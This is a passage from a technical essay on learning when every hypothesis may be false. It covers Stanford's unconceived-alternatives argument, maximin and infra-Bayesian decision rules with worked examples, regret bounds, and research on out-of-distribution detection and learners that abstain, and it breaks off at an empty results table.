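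Stanford supports the third premise with nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that all parts of the body send particles to the reproductive organs, which pass them on to the offspring. In Stanford's account, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time did not rule out this explanation, and later biologists adopted it.

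Critics of the fourth premise argue that science now has far more people, better instruments and better statistical methods. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that most scientific work in history dates from after about 1950, and that the most successful theories have changed little since then. Failures from the nineteenth century may therefore be a poor guide to the present. Stanford replies that modern science may explore fewer radical alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants reward work that stays close to accepted ideas. A larger scientific community helps only if its members explore different alternatives, so growth alone does not settle the dispute.

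A second reply accepts the history but denies that it undermines every part of a theory. Philosophers such as Stathis Psillos and Philip Kitcher argue that the parts of old theories that produced their successes tend to survive in later ones. Stanford answers that we can often identify those parts only in hindsight, by checking which ones the later theory kept. Scientists at the time usually considered the discarded parts essential too.

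The first premise also has exceptions, because some claims are supported by more than the elimination of their rivals. Stanford accepts that one of these is the claim that fossils are the remains of living things. The argument is strongest for theories about things that scientists can only infer.

If the argument works, it gives a learner a reason to assign the catch-all a substantial prior, based on how often similar learners have missed something important. It gives no value for P(data | C), so it doesn't help the learner predict. It also doesn't require the learner to stop using its current theory. Stanford thinks scientists should keep using successful theories as tools for prediction. The alternatives he has in mind fit the existing evidence about as well as the accepted theory does, so a learner that misses them loses little predictive accuracy under familiar conditions. It can lose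 much more in a new regime, where the theories may make different predictions and the learner has only one of them.

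## Choosing actions by their worst case over a set of possibilities

A learner that lacks the true theory of its environment may still know some facts about it. Suppose a bet's chance of winning changes from day to day in a way that none of the learner's theories describes, but always stays between 30% and 90%. The statement that the chance stays in this range is true, even though all the learner's theories that give an exact chance for each day are false. The learner can use such statements as hypotheses and choose the action with the best worst case among the possibilities they allow.

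### Lower expectations and the maximin rule

The learner represents the statement by a set K, which contains every probability distribution that the statement allows. The lower expectation of a payoff f is its smallest expected value over the set:

E_K[f] = min E_P[f], over all P in K.

The maximin rule picks the action with the highest lower expectation, which is the action's lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions. Theorists usually work with credal sets, which are closed and convex sets of distributions. A closed set includes its limits, so the minimum exists. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures doesn't change which action the rule picks, because an average of expected values is never below the lowest of them.

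Suppose the learner can take the bet, which pays 1 if it wins, or a safe option that pays 0.4.

| | Chance is 0.3 | Chance is 0.6 | Chance is 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bet | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

A maximin learner takes the safe option. A learner that replaces the range with a single estimate of 0.6 takes the bet. After 1,000 rounds, the maximin learner is about 100 ahead if the chance is 0.3 and about 500 behind if it is 0.9. Using the single estimate does better whenever the average chance is above 0.4, but the learner has no evidence that it is. Economists call this lack of known probabilities Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risks with known probabilities.

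Lower expectations do not add up as ordinary ones do. The bet has a lower expectation of 0.3, and the opposite bet, which pays 1 when the first one loses, has a lower expectation of 0.1. Together they always pay exactly 1. Maximin therefore favours hedging. When the next symbol could be anything, the maximin choice is the coin flip that protects Gilboa and Samuelson's learner.

The learner also needs a way to choose the credal set. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring it from several training sets collected under different conditions, and extends standard bounds on prediction error to credal sets. For example, if 10%, 14% and 20% of patients at three hospitals have a disease, the smallest credal set containing all three rates runs from 10% to 20%, so a fourth hospital with a rate of 30% would fall outside it.

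### Why an agent's hypotheses cannot contain its world

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and action built on such sets. Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy set it out in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. As *Embedded Agency* does, they argue that an agent which is part of the world can't have the true environment among its hypotheses. The agent must also be able to compute with its hypotheses, and the world may contain other agents that are more complex. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adds that any family of distributions that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

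*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) applies the argument to pairs of agents. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) notes that the diagonal argument also applies, because an agent that could predict its own next action exactly could do the opposite.

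A reader of Gelb's post objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it can't compute. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are hard to compute for large networks. But for a network of n points with every pair linked, the first returns n and the second returns 1, so the learner can identify the function with one query. The reply was that such cases are rare and contrived, and that a class people can write down and a learner can learn is very unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it makes the conclusion a judgement about practical hypothesis classes rather than a theorem.

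### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

An imprecise hypothesis describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example "every other bit is a 0". Suppose the even-numbered bits of a sequence are all 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule, so every computable theory of the whole sequence is false. A learner with the imprecise hypothesis can predict 0 on the even bits and flip a coin on the odd ones. It then predicts 75% of the bits correctly on average, whatever the odd bits are.

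Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's predictor whose probabilities add up to one can learn such partial patterns, even though the predictor's guarantee assumes that the whole sequence is computable. They also proved that the original version can fail on very simple patterns.

The growing-gap sequence also satisfies the imprecise hypothesis that, in the long run, at least nine symbols in ten are 0. This hypothesis alone guarantees a long-run payoff of at least 0.9 to a learner that always predicts 0.

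Gelb uses a betting game to show how an imprecise hypothesis can protect an agent from a better-informed opponent. Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to be yes or no, and chooses which one to ask. The other player can refuse to bet, or can answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether he will be right, so he expects to gain 5 cents per round. But Omega can predict his answers, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents per round.

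Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses. Her worst case is Bob's loss if she bets and zero if she refuses, so she refuses. The example depends on Omega predicting everything the players do. If either player could answer by flipping a coin that Omega couldn't predict, that player would gain 5 cents on average.

### An update that keeps the value of ruled-out branches

A learner that uses maximin needs an update rule that respects its earlier plans, and the obvious one doesn't. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The learner sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails", in one of two possible environments:

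- In Copy, it earns 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 if it doesn't.
- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Calculated before the toss, the expected payoff of always saying "tails" is 0.5 in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Naming the side the coin shows has an expected payoff of 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Always saying "tails" is therefore the maximin choice among plans that don't randomise.

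Suppose the coin lands heads. If the learner discards the tails branch, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the learner no longer has any reason to follow its plan. To avoid this, it can keep counting the payoff it would have expected if the coin had landed tails. The tails branch contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse Heads.

| Answer after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
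|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The learner again prefers "tails". In general, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a distribution scaled down by the probability it gave to the data, and b is the expected payoff from the branches that the data have ruled out. The scaling preserves the difference between a distribution that gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and one that gave it 0.01. The learner values an action by the smallest total, over all the pairs, of the expected payoff under m plus b, and rescales after each update.

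A branch that can no longer happen can still affect the choice, because the worst environment for the whole plan may not be the worst one for the branch that occurred. With a single distribution, b adds the same amount to every action, so it has no effect, and the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

### What regret means when hypotheses are imprecise

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, a model M assigns to each action a a set of distributions over what the learner might observe. M is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the action taken. That distribution may change from round to round and may depend on everything the learner has done. Let f(a) be the worst expected reward of action a under M. The learner's regret over T rounds is

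T × max f(a) − (the learner's expected total reward),

calculated for the least favourable environment that M allows.

Several models can be true at once. If a bet wins with probability 0.8 every round, then a model that puts this probability between 0.3 and 0.9 is true, and so is one that puts it between 0.7 and 0.9. If the learner also has a safe option worth 0.4, the models' maximin values are 0.4 and 0.7. A learner with low regret against every true model must therefore earn nearly 0.7 per round, so it can't stay with the safe option.

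This standard is deliberately weaker than comparison with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that, when an environment can respond to the learner over several steps, regret against the best action can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

One method for a finite list of models works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, who profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts contradict it. The market sets its odds so that total wealth never changes. No bettor can profit indefinitely, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true model. With 1,000 models, there is a 99% probability that the total forecasting error, measured by a squared distance between distributions, stays below 12.2 no matter how much data arrives. Ordinary Bayesian updating has a similar bound when one of its precise theories is true.

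A forecast can agree with a true model and still lead to bad decisions. If the model implies only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, then a forecast of 0.9 agrees with the model but is too optimistic. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate rewards.

One of the paper's bounds covers tasks that repeat in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. Over T episodes, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound assumes that:

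- the states and actions are finite in number, and the learner observes the states;
- for each step, state and action, some fixed set contains every distribution of the next state and reward that can occur;
- the environment could behave, within those sets, so that the expected reward over the rest of an episode is never above 1.

The learner does not know the sets in advance. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3), so this bound is better for large T, but it is still loose. With 5 steps, 10 states and 3 actions, it guarantees regret per episode below 0.1 only after about 7.5 million episodes. The algorithm is computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

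For a simpler class of problems without states, Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave a bound that grew with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses. The 2025 paper reduces this to linear growth.

### The first working agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between "arms" with unknown rewards. The agent stores only the corner points of its set of possibilities, because the worst case always occurs at one of them. When the set had a single member, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test problems.

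In one experiment with a two-armed bandit, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. It learned nothing from the results, and its regret could reach 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent certain that the first arm was better could have a regret of up to 0.5 per step, though one with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

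A more revealing experiment included a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better-looking arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The published regrets imply that each run had 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of this loss per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent put the safe and risky worlds in a set without giving them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents gave the risky worlds a prior probability of 99% or 1%. The table shows results for the agents that always took the action they currently valued most.

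| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with a good prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would avoid the trap if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%, because the trap's average loss would then outweigh the higher reward.

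Both kinds of agent also had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a shift outside the hypothesis class. Aryal and colleagues call the agent a proof of concept. It handles only small, stateless problems, and its regret still grows linearly with time.

### Penalising distance from the models

A set has a hard edge, because the learner takes a chance of 0.30 fully into account and ignores a chance of 0.29. Economists have proposed a gradual alternative. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci consider a decision-maker with a set Q of models who fears that all of them are false. A common version of their rule values an action at

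min [E_P(payoff) + λ × (KL divergence of P from the closest model in Q)],

where the minimum is over every distribution P, inside Q or not. The number λ is the price of moving away from the models, so a low λ means that the decision-maker trusts them little.

Suppose the only model gives the bet a 60% chance of winning, and measure the divergence with natural logarithms. If λ = 1, the bet is worth 0.477 and the decision-maker takes it over the safe 0.4. If λ = 0.5, the bet is worth 0.366 and the decision-maker refuses it. If Q is instead the range from 0.3 to 0.9, the value with λ = 1 is 0.21, which is below the maximin value of 0.3 because the rule also covers chances below 0.3. As λ grows, the value rises towards 0.3, so maximin over Q is the limiting case in which the decision-maker trusts the set completely.

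By definition, the rule also guarantees that an action's true expected payoff is at least its value minus λ times the divergence of the truth from Q. This guarantee weakens gradually as the divergence grows. If the model gives a 60% chance, λ = 1 and the true chance is 30%, the action's value is 0.477 and the divergence is 0.184. The guaranteed payoff is then 0.477 − 0.184 = 0.293, and the actual expected payoff is 0.3.

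It is unclear how a decision-maker should choose λ. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025) lets λ depend on the evidence. The better the agent's models explain past observations, the less it fears misspecification. In the long run, the agent may act like an ordinary Bayesian, stay moderately cautious or use maximin, depending on whether its models are false and how quickly its fear grows when they fail to explain the evidence.

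The agent's behaviour can also cycle. Suppose its model explains the safe option well and the bet badly. Each spell of betting makes the agent more cautious, until it returns to the safe option. The model then fits the new observations, so the caution fades and the agent bets again. After a regime shift, such an agent would become cautious without needing a new theory, but it might also lose that caution too soon.

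### What happens when every imprecise hypothesis fails

Appel and Kosoy's guarantee requires at least one of the learner's models to be true, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring a precise theory to be true. The learner can always meet this requirement by including the hypothesis that anything may happen, but this guarantees only what the learner could earn without any knowledge.

Even the hypothesis that "anything may happen" can be useful. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a learner that has low regret on every hypothesis in its class but fails badly outside it. Its hypotheses are all bandits, in which the observations after a given action are independent draws from one distribution. One action is better than the other whatever the learner observes. The learner plays the worse action for as long as its observations alternate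 between 0 and 1, then switches permanently to the better one. Under any of its hypotheses, the alternation soon breaks, so the expected loss is only about two rounds. If the environment really does alternate, the learner plays the worse action forever. The post describes the example as contrived. Low regret on "anything may happen" would rule out this behaviour, because the better action has the higher payoff in every case.

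A guarantee over the whole history also does not require a learner to adapt after a regime shift. Suppose a learner has the hypotheses "the bet wins 70% to 90% of the time" and "anything may happen", and can still take the safe 0.4. The bet wins 80% of the time for 5,000 rounds and then never wins again. Over all 10,000 rounds only the second hypothesis is true, and it guarantees a total of about 4,000. The learner has already earned that much by the time of the shift, so the bound would hold even if it earned nothing afterwards. A sensible algorithm would abandon the bet long before the end.

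Imprecise hypotheses also don't help with irreversible mistakes, such as choosing the wrong one of two doors. The 2023 post called the general guarantees then available for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak". The 2025 bounds are stronger, but they depend on the assumption that each episode starts afresh, which avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes.

### Is maximin too cautious?

Maximin compares actions by their worst expected payoffs, not their worst outcomes. This partly answers the usual complaint that a learner that plans for the worst will do nothing useful, because almost any action could end in disaster. A person who knows that a flight has at most a one in a million chance of crashing can still board it, because the worst case is that chance and not a certain crash.

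Another reply is that the learner can put a prior over its imprecise hypotheses and apply the worst case only within each one. Suppose it gives a 5% probability to a hypothesis under which every action earns nothing. Including that hypothesis multiplies every action's value by 0.95, so their ranking stays the same. A hypothesis affects the choice only if some actions do better under it than others.

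If a bet's chance of winning is unknown but fixed, the learner can also become less cautious by learning that chance. It should treat each possible chance as a separate hypothesis and find the right one by betting. In the opening example, 50 trial bets would lose at most 5 on average compared with the safe option, and could reveal a gain of 0.5 per round. The learner should use the set of possibilities for uncertainty that past observations can't resolve, such as a chance of winning that may be different tomorrow.

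These replies don't justify choosing by the worst case among the possibilities that remain in the set. With the same set, a bolder choice can be justified by minimax regret, a rule that minimises the most the learner could lose by not having chosen the other action. Taking the bet could lose the learner at most 0.1 per round, if the chance is 0.3, whereas taking the safe option could mean giving up 0.5, if the chance is 0.9. Minimax regret therefore takes the bet that maximin refuses. Maximin instead guarantees a payoff of at least 0.4, which matters most to a learner that can't survive a low payoff.

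The result also depends heavily on which possibilities the learner puts in the set and which it assigns probabilities. In the trap experiment, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would pull the better-looking arm if it gave the risky world a probability of 1%, but would avoid that arm at 5%. An agent that puts the risky world in the set avoids the arm no matter how unlikely that world is.

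## Recognising unfamiliar inputs in trained AI systems

A trained AI system can often safely decline to answer. If someone shows a photograph of an airplane to a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, neither label is right, so the program should flag the photograph and leave it to a person. Deciding which inputs to flag is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A detector should let the classifier label inputs from the distribution that produced the training data and flag all others. It has to learn this without seeing any examples of the inputs it should flag.

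Most detectors calculate a score for each input and flag the input if its score falls below a threshold. One measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Another measure, the false acceptance rate (FPR@95), is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Guessing gives 95%.

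### Scores from labels, features and densities

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. A neural network calculates a number for each class, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The detector flags an input if its largest probability is low. But the probabilities cover only the known classes, so a classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide all the probability between "cat" and "dog" when shown an airplane, and may well give one of them 99%. A Bayesian whose theories are all false must likewise divide all belief among them.

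Feature-based detectors use the list of numbers, called features, from which the network calculates its logits. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class,

min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where z is the input's features, μ_c is their average for class c, and Σ describes how much they usually vary. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has one of 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the distance in the first and only 0.25 in the second. Inputs with a large distance get flagged.

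Density-based detectors use a generative model to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution, and flag improbable inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this approach, which seems the most principled, can fail completely. They trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Encoding new photographs of the same kind took 3.46 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, while photographs of house numbers, a subject absent from the training data, took only 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher probability, so the model assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar photographs, by about 3,300 bits per image.

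A detector that flags improbable inputs can accept unusual ones. Suppose a biased coin gives a 1 with probability 0.9. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all 1s, so the detector would accept it. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ninety 1s, but it turns up only once in 38,000 runs, because so many different sequences have about ninety 1s.

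The problem persists for models of raw pixels. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several methods that recalibrate the likelihood. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, corrects the ordering by distorting images more when they are less similar to stored training images.

In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) got better results by estimating the density of features instead of pixels. With features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, their detector had an average AUROC of 0.932 on four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.931 for a method based on distance to the nearest training examples. With features from another network, MAE, the two methods had AUROCs of 0.638 and 0.666 respectively,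 so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of score.

### What familiar data can teach a detector

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any method could learn to detect unfamiliar inputs. They call detection learnable if, as familiar data accumulate, the learner's expected error rate approaches that of the best rule available to it. The same guaranteed rate of convergence must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might occur. The learner doesn't know α, the share of future inputs that will be unfamiliar.

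Let R_in(h) be the error rate of rule h on familiar inputs and R_out(h) its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Learnability requires that, for every α from 0 up to 1,

min [(1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h)] = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h),

where each minimum is over all the available rules. In other words, the learner must not have to trade one kind of error against the other. For a single pair of distributions mixed in unknown proportions, this condition is also sufficient.

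When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no single rule can minimise errors on both. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and its faulty readings evenly between 8 and 18. Accepting every reading makes no errors on normal ones, and flagging every reading makes none on faulty ones. But a fifth of each kind lies between 8 and 10, where a rule must either accept or flag. If 10% of readings are faulty, accepting everything in that range gives an overall error rate of 2%, while flagging it all gives 18%. If 90% are faulty, the figures are reversed. Which case applies can't be determined from normal readings alone.

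Even without overlap, detection can fail if too many unfamiliar distributions are possible. After 20 normal readings between 0 and 10, every value in that range could be normal, or only a few thousand particular values could be, with a fault producing values between them. A detector that accepts values between its readings would miss the fault in the second case, while one that flags them would raise false alarms in the first. More readings don't show which is true, because the list of normal values could be longer still. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for rules of limited flexibility. They conclude that we shouldn't expect any detector to work everywhere, which resembles Janssen's result about goodness-of-fit tests.

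Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that non-overlap is not enough, even if the learner can use any rule and any amount of data. They also show that a little more structure, such as a minimum distance between normal and faulty readings, helps a great deal. If every faulty reading is more than 1 away from every possible normal reading, the detector can accept any reading within 1 of a normal reading it has already seen and flag the rest. It never accepts a faulty reading, so its only errors are false alarms.

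The number of readings the detector needs depends on the distribution. With 20 random readings spread evenly from 0 to 10, it wrongly flags about 2% of new normal readings. With 20 readings spread from 0 to 1,000, it wrongly flags 96%, and it needs about 2,000 readings to bring that down to 2%. No fixed sample size works for every range, so detection is not learnable in the sense of Fang and colleagues. However, each range has some sample size that is enough, and the learner can test whether it has enough readings by measuring how often the detector flags fresh normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability. If the learner knows a limit on the width of the range, a single sample size works for every range within that limit.

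They prove similar results for distributions that merely don't overlap, provided one of the two has a density of known smoothness. These results partly explain why detectors often work in practice. However, the gap of 1 is an assumption about readings the learner has never seen, and no number of normal readings can confirm it.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training a classifier does not require it to learn the differences that a detector needs. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs.

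Confidence scores can also be low for familiar inputs that are ambiguous. A classifier may be unsure how to label a photograph of a desk with a lamp on it, although such photographs are common in its training data. When Li and colleagues compared familiar photographs that had several valid labels with unfamiliar ones, confidence scores distinguished them with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image classifiers, detectors based on confidence accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar inputs as familiar.

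They also tested the usual remedies:

- Larger networks and more training data help slowly. On a hard set of unfamiliar images, even the largest network's features left an irreducible error of more than 5%, meaning that no detector using them could be expected to reach an AUROC of 0.95.
- Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's parameters. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so detection gets worse with more data.
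- Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks. But it cut accuracy by over 10% on inputs whose appearance had changed while their labels had not.
- An extra class for "anything else" works only for things like its examples. A network that learned to separate keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice.

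The extra class is a catch-all hypothesis with a definite likelihood learned from its examples, so it covers only inputs that resemble them.

Li and colleagues also explain why better density models need not help. A detector should compare an input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution with its probability under the familiar one, and a density model gives only the second. For example, suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, respectively. The best detector flags large values. A correct density model of the familiar inputs also flags very negative values, even though these are almost certainly familiar. A model that put the mean at minus a million would describe the data very badly, but it would rank inputs almost exactly as the best detector does.

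The responses so far mostly refine this argument. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) shows that some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. In one benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar memos had been in its training data. Retraining without them raised it to 0.911. But in 19 settings without this fault, a classifier that saw labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs reached 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples did as well, which supports Li and colleagues.

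*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of one network that differed only in how researchers had trained them. A version's accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well detectors of unfamiliar inputs worked on it. Detectors that used richer internal features were more robust across training methods.

Detectors seem to measure something different from what people want to know, but the two often agree, as the AUROC of 0.93 with DINOv2 features shows. They agree least when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* with 655 images from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. The images had ImageNet labels but showed something outside all 1,000 classes. Among pairings of 21 detectors with eight classifiers, the best still accepted 64.4% of the images as familiar. On NINCO,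 an earlier benchmark, the best detector for one of these classifiers accepted only 16.9%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that measure how well an image matches a written label. A detector can compare how well the image matches the 1,000 familiar names with how well it matches the names of other things. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar.

| Names of other things | Average of eight models | Best model |
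|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| From a general dictionary | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Lookalikes of each class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names | 13.8% | 6.0% |

Nobody would have the correct names in advance, but the last row shows that these models' features contain most of the information needed. The detector lacks a list of alternatives, as do the tests for a change of regime.

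Examples of unfamiliar inputs are a poor substitute for that list. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors to such examples and tested them either on new images from the same unfamiliar dataset or on a dataset left out of the fitting. For ImageNet classifiers, a linear detector using all the features had an AUROC of 0.989 on the same dataset and 0.917 on the left-out one, compared with 0.891 for a score that needed no examples. For classifiers of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.945 on the same dataset to 0.747 on the left-out one, below the 0.808 of the score that needed no examples, because the detector had learned to recognise particular datasets.

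### When the input is familiar but the answer has changed

All these detectors examine only the input, so they can't detect a change in the correct answer. If a program screens images for illegal content and the law changes, the images may look the same as before. The detector's scores then keep the same distribution, so it flags the same share of images. Better features would not help, because the input contains no trace of the change. The program needs feedback on its answers, and it could apply a CUSUM test to that feedback.

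A grainy photograph of a dog may be unlike anything in the training data, but the correct label is still "dog", and users would usually prefer that answer to a warning that the image is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide whether they want a system to detect a change or to keep working despite it.

A detector that examines inputs one at a time will also miss a change in their order, such as when a fair coin starts to alternate between heads and tails.

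### Guarantees for abstaining

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, assume that the correct answers stay the same and let the inputs change in any way at all. The learner has labelled inputs from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a test distribution Q. The function that gives the correct labels is the same for both and belongs to the learner's class. In what they call PQ learning, the learner must ensure that, with high probability,

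(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q that it labels wrongly) ≤ ε.

The limit on abstention applies to P because the learner may be right to abstain on all of Q if Q is entirely new. The learner's abstention rate on Q exceeds its rate on P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

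1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such classifier remains.

Suppose a machine is safe when its reading lies in some unknown interval. In training, readings from 4 to 6 were safe, and the nearest unsafe ones were 2 and 9. Some intervals that fit these data include 3 and others don't, so Rejectron abstains near 3 if many test readings fall there. It can label a reading of 20 unsafe, even if no training reading was above 10, because no interval that fits the data includes 20. Rejectron thus abstains where classifiers that fit the training data disagree, and they may still agree on an unfamiliar input. If safe readings don't form an interval, the label for 20 may be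 wrong.

Unlabelled test inputs are essential because, without them, an opponent who found a single mislabelled input could submit it repeatedly. Rejectron sees the test inputs before deciding where to abstain, so it can react to a cluster of repeated inputs.

The guarantee requires more data than ordinary learning. With n examples of each kind, ε is of order √(d/n), compared with d/n when the distribution does not change, where d measures the flexibility of the class. For intervals d is 2, so with n = 10,000 these rates are about 1.4% and 0.02%, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the class is misspecified and its best function errs on up to a fraction η of inputs in each regime, no method can guarantee a total below the order of √η. When η is 1%, this limit is roughly 10%, again ignoring constants.

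### Imitation learners that know when to stop

A wrong answer matters more when it affects what happens next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to a learner that imitates an expert, such as a car that learns from a human driver. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only of the situations in the new environment, like dashcam footage without the steering commands.

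The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks a policy that fits the recorded actions and a small set of validators, which are other policies that also fit. The learner follows its policy until a validator would act differently, then stops. SeqRejectron chooses the validators so that, on recordings from the new environment, they rarely disagree with the learner's policy later than the expert would. If the expert's policy is in the class, the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and it incurs little more cost than the expert before stopping in the new one. The stopping rate and the extra cost both shrink like √(log N/n) for N policies and n recordings from each environment. Episode length matters only through its effect on N and the largest possible cost. The constants are large, so with a million policies and a million recordings from each environment, the bound at 95% confidence is still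 about 14%, with cost measured as a share of the largest possible.

Goel and colleagues also cover an expert whose policy is outside the class. Let Δ be the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. Both bounds then grow by a term of order √Δ. The published constants are large, so the result is weak unless Δ is very small. Even with unlimited data, the bounds allow both quantities to reach about 60% when Δ is 1%, and about 6% when Δ is 0.01%. In an episode of 100 steps, a policy that departs from the expert once in 1,000 steps has a Δ of nearly 10%, which is too high for the bounds to guarantee anything.

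The experiments are more encouraging. Goel and colleagues trained learners on 30 demonstrations and let an expert take over whenever a learner stopped. The table shows how much of the performance gap between the unaided learner and the expert this closed in the new environment.

| Task | Change | Gap closed | Training episodes with a handover |
|---|---|---|---|
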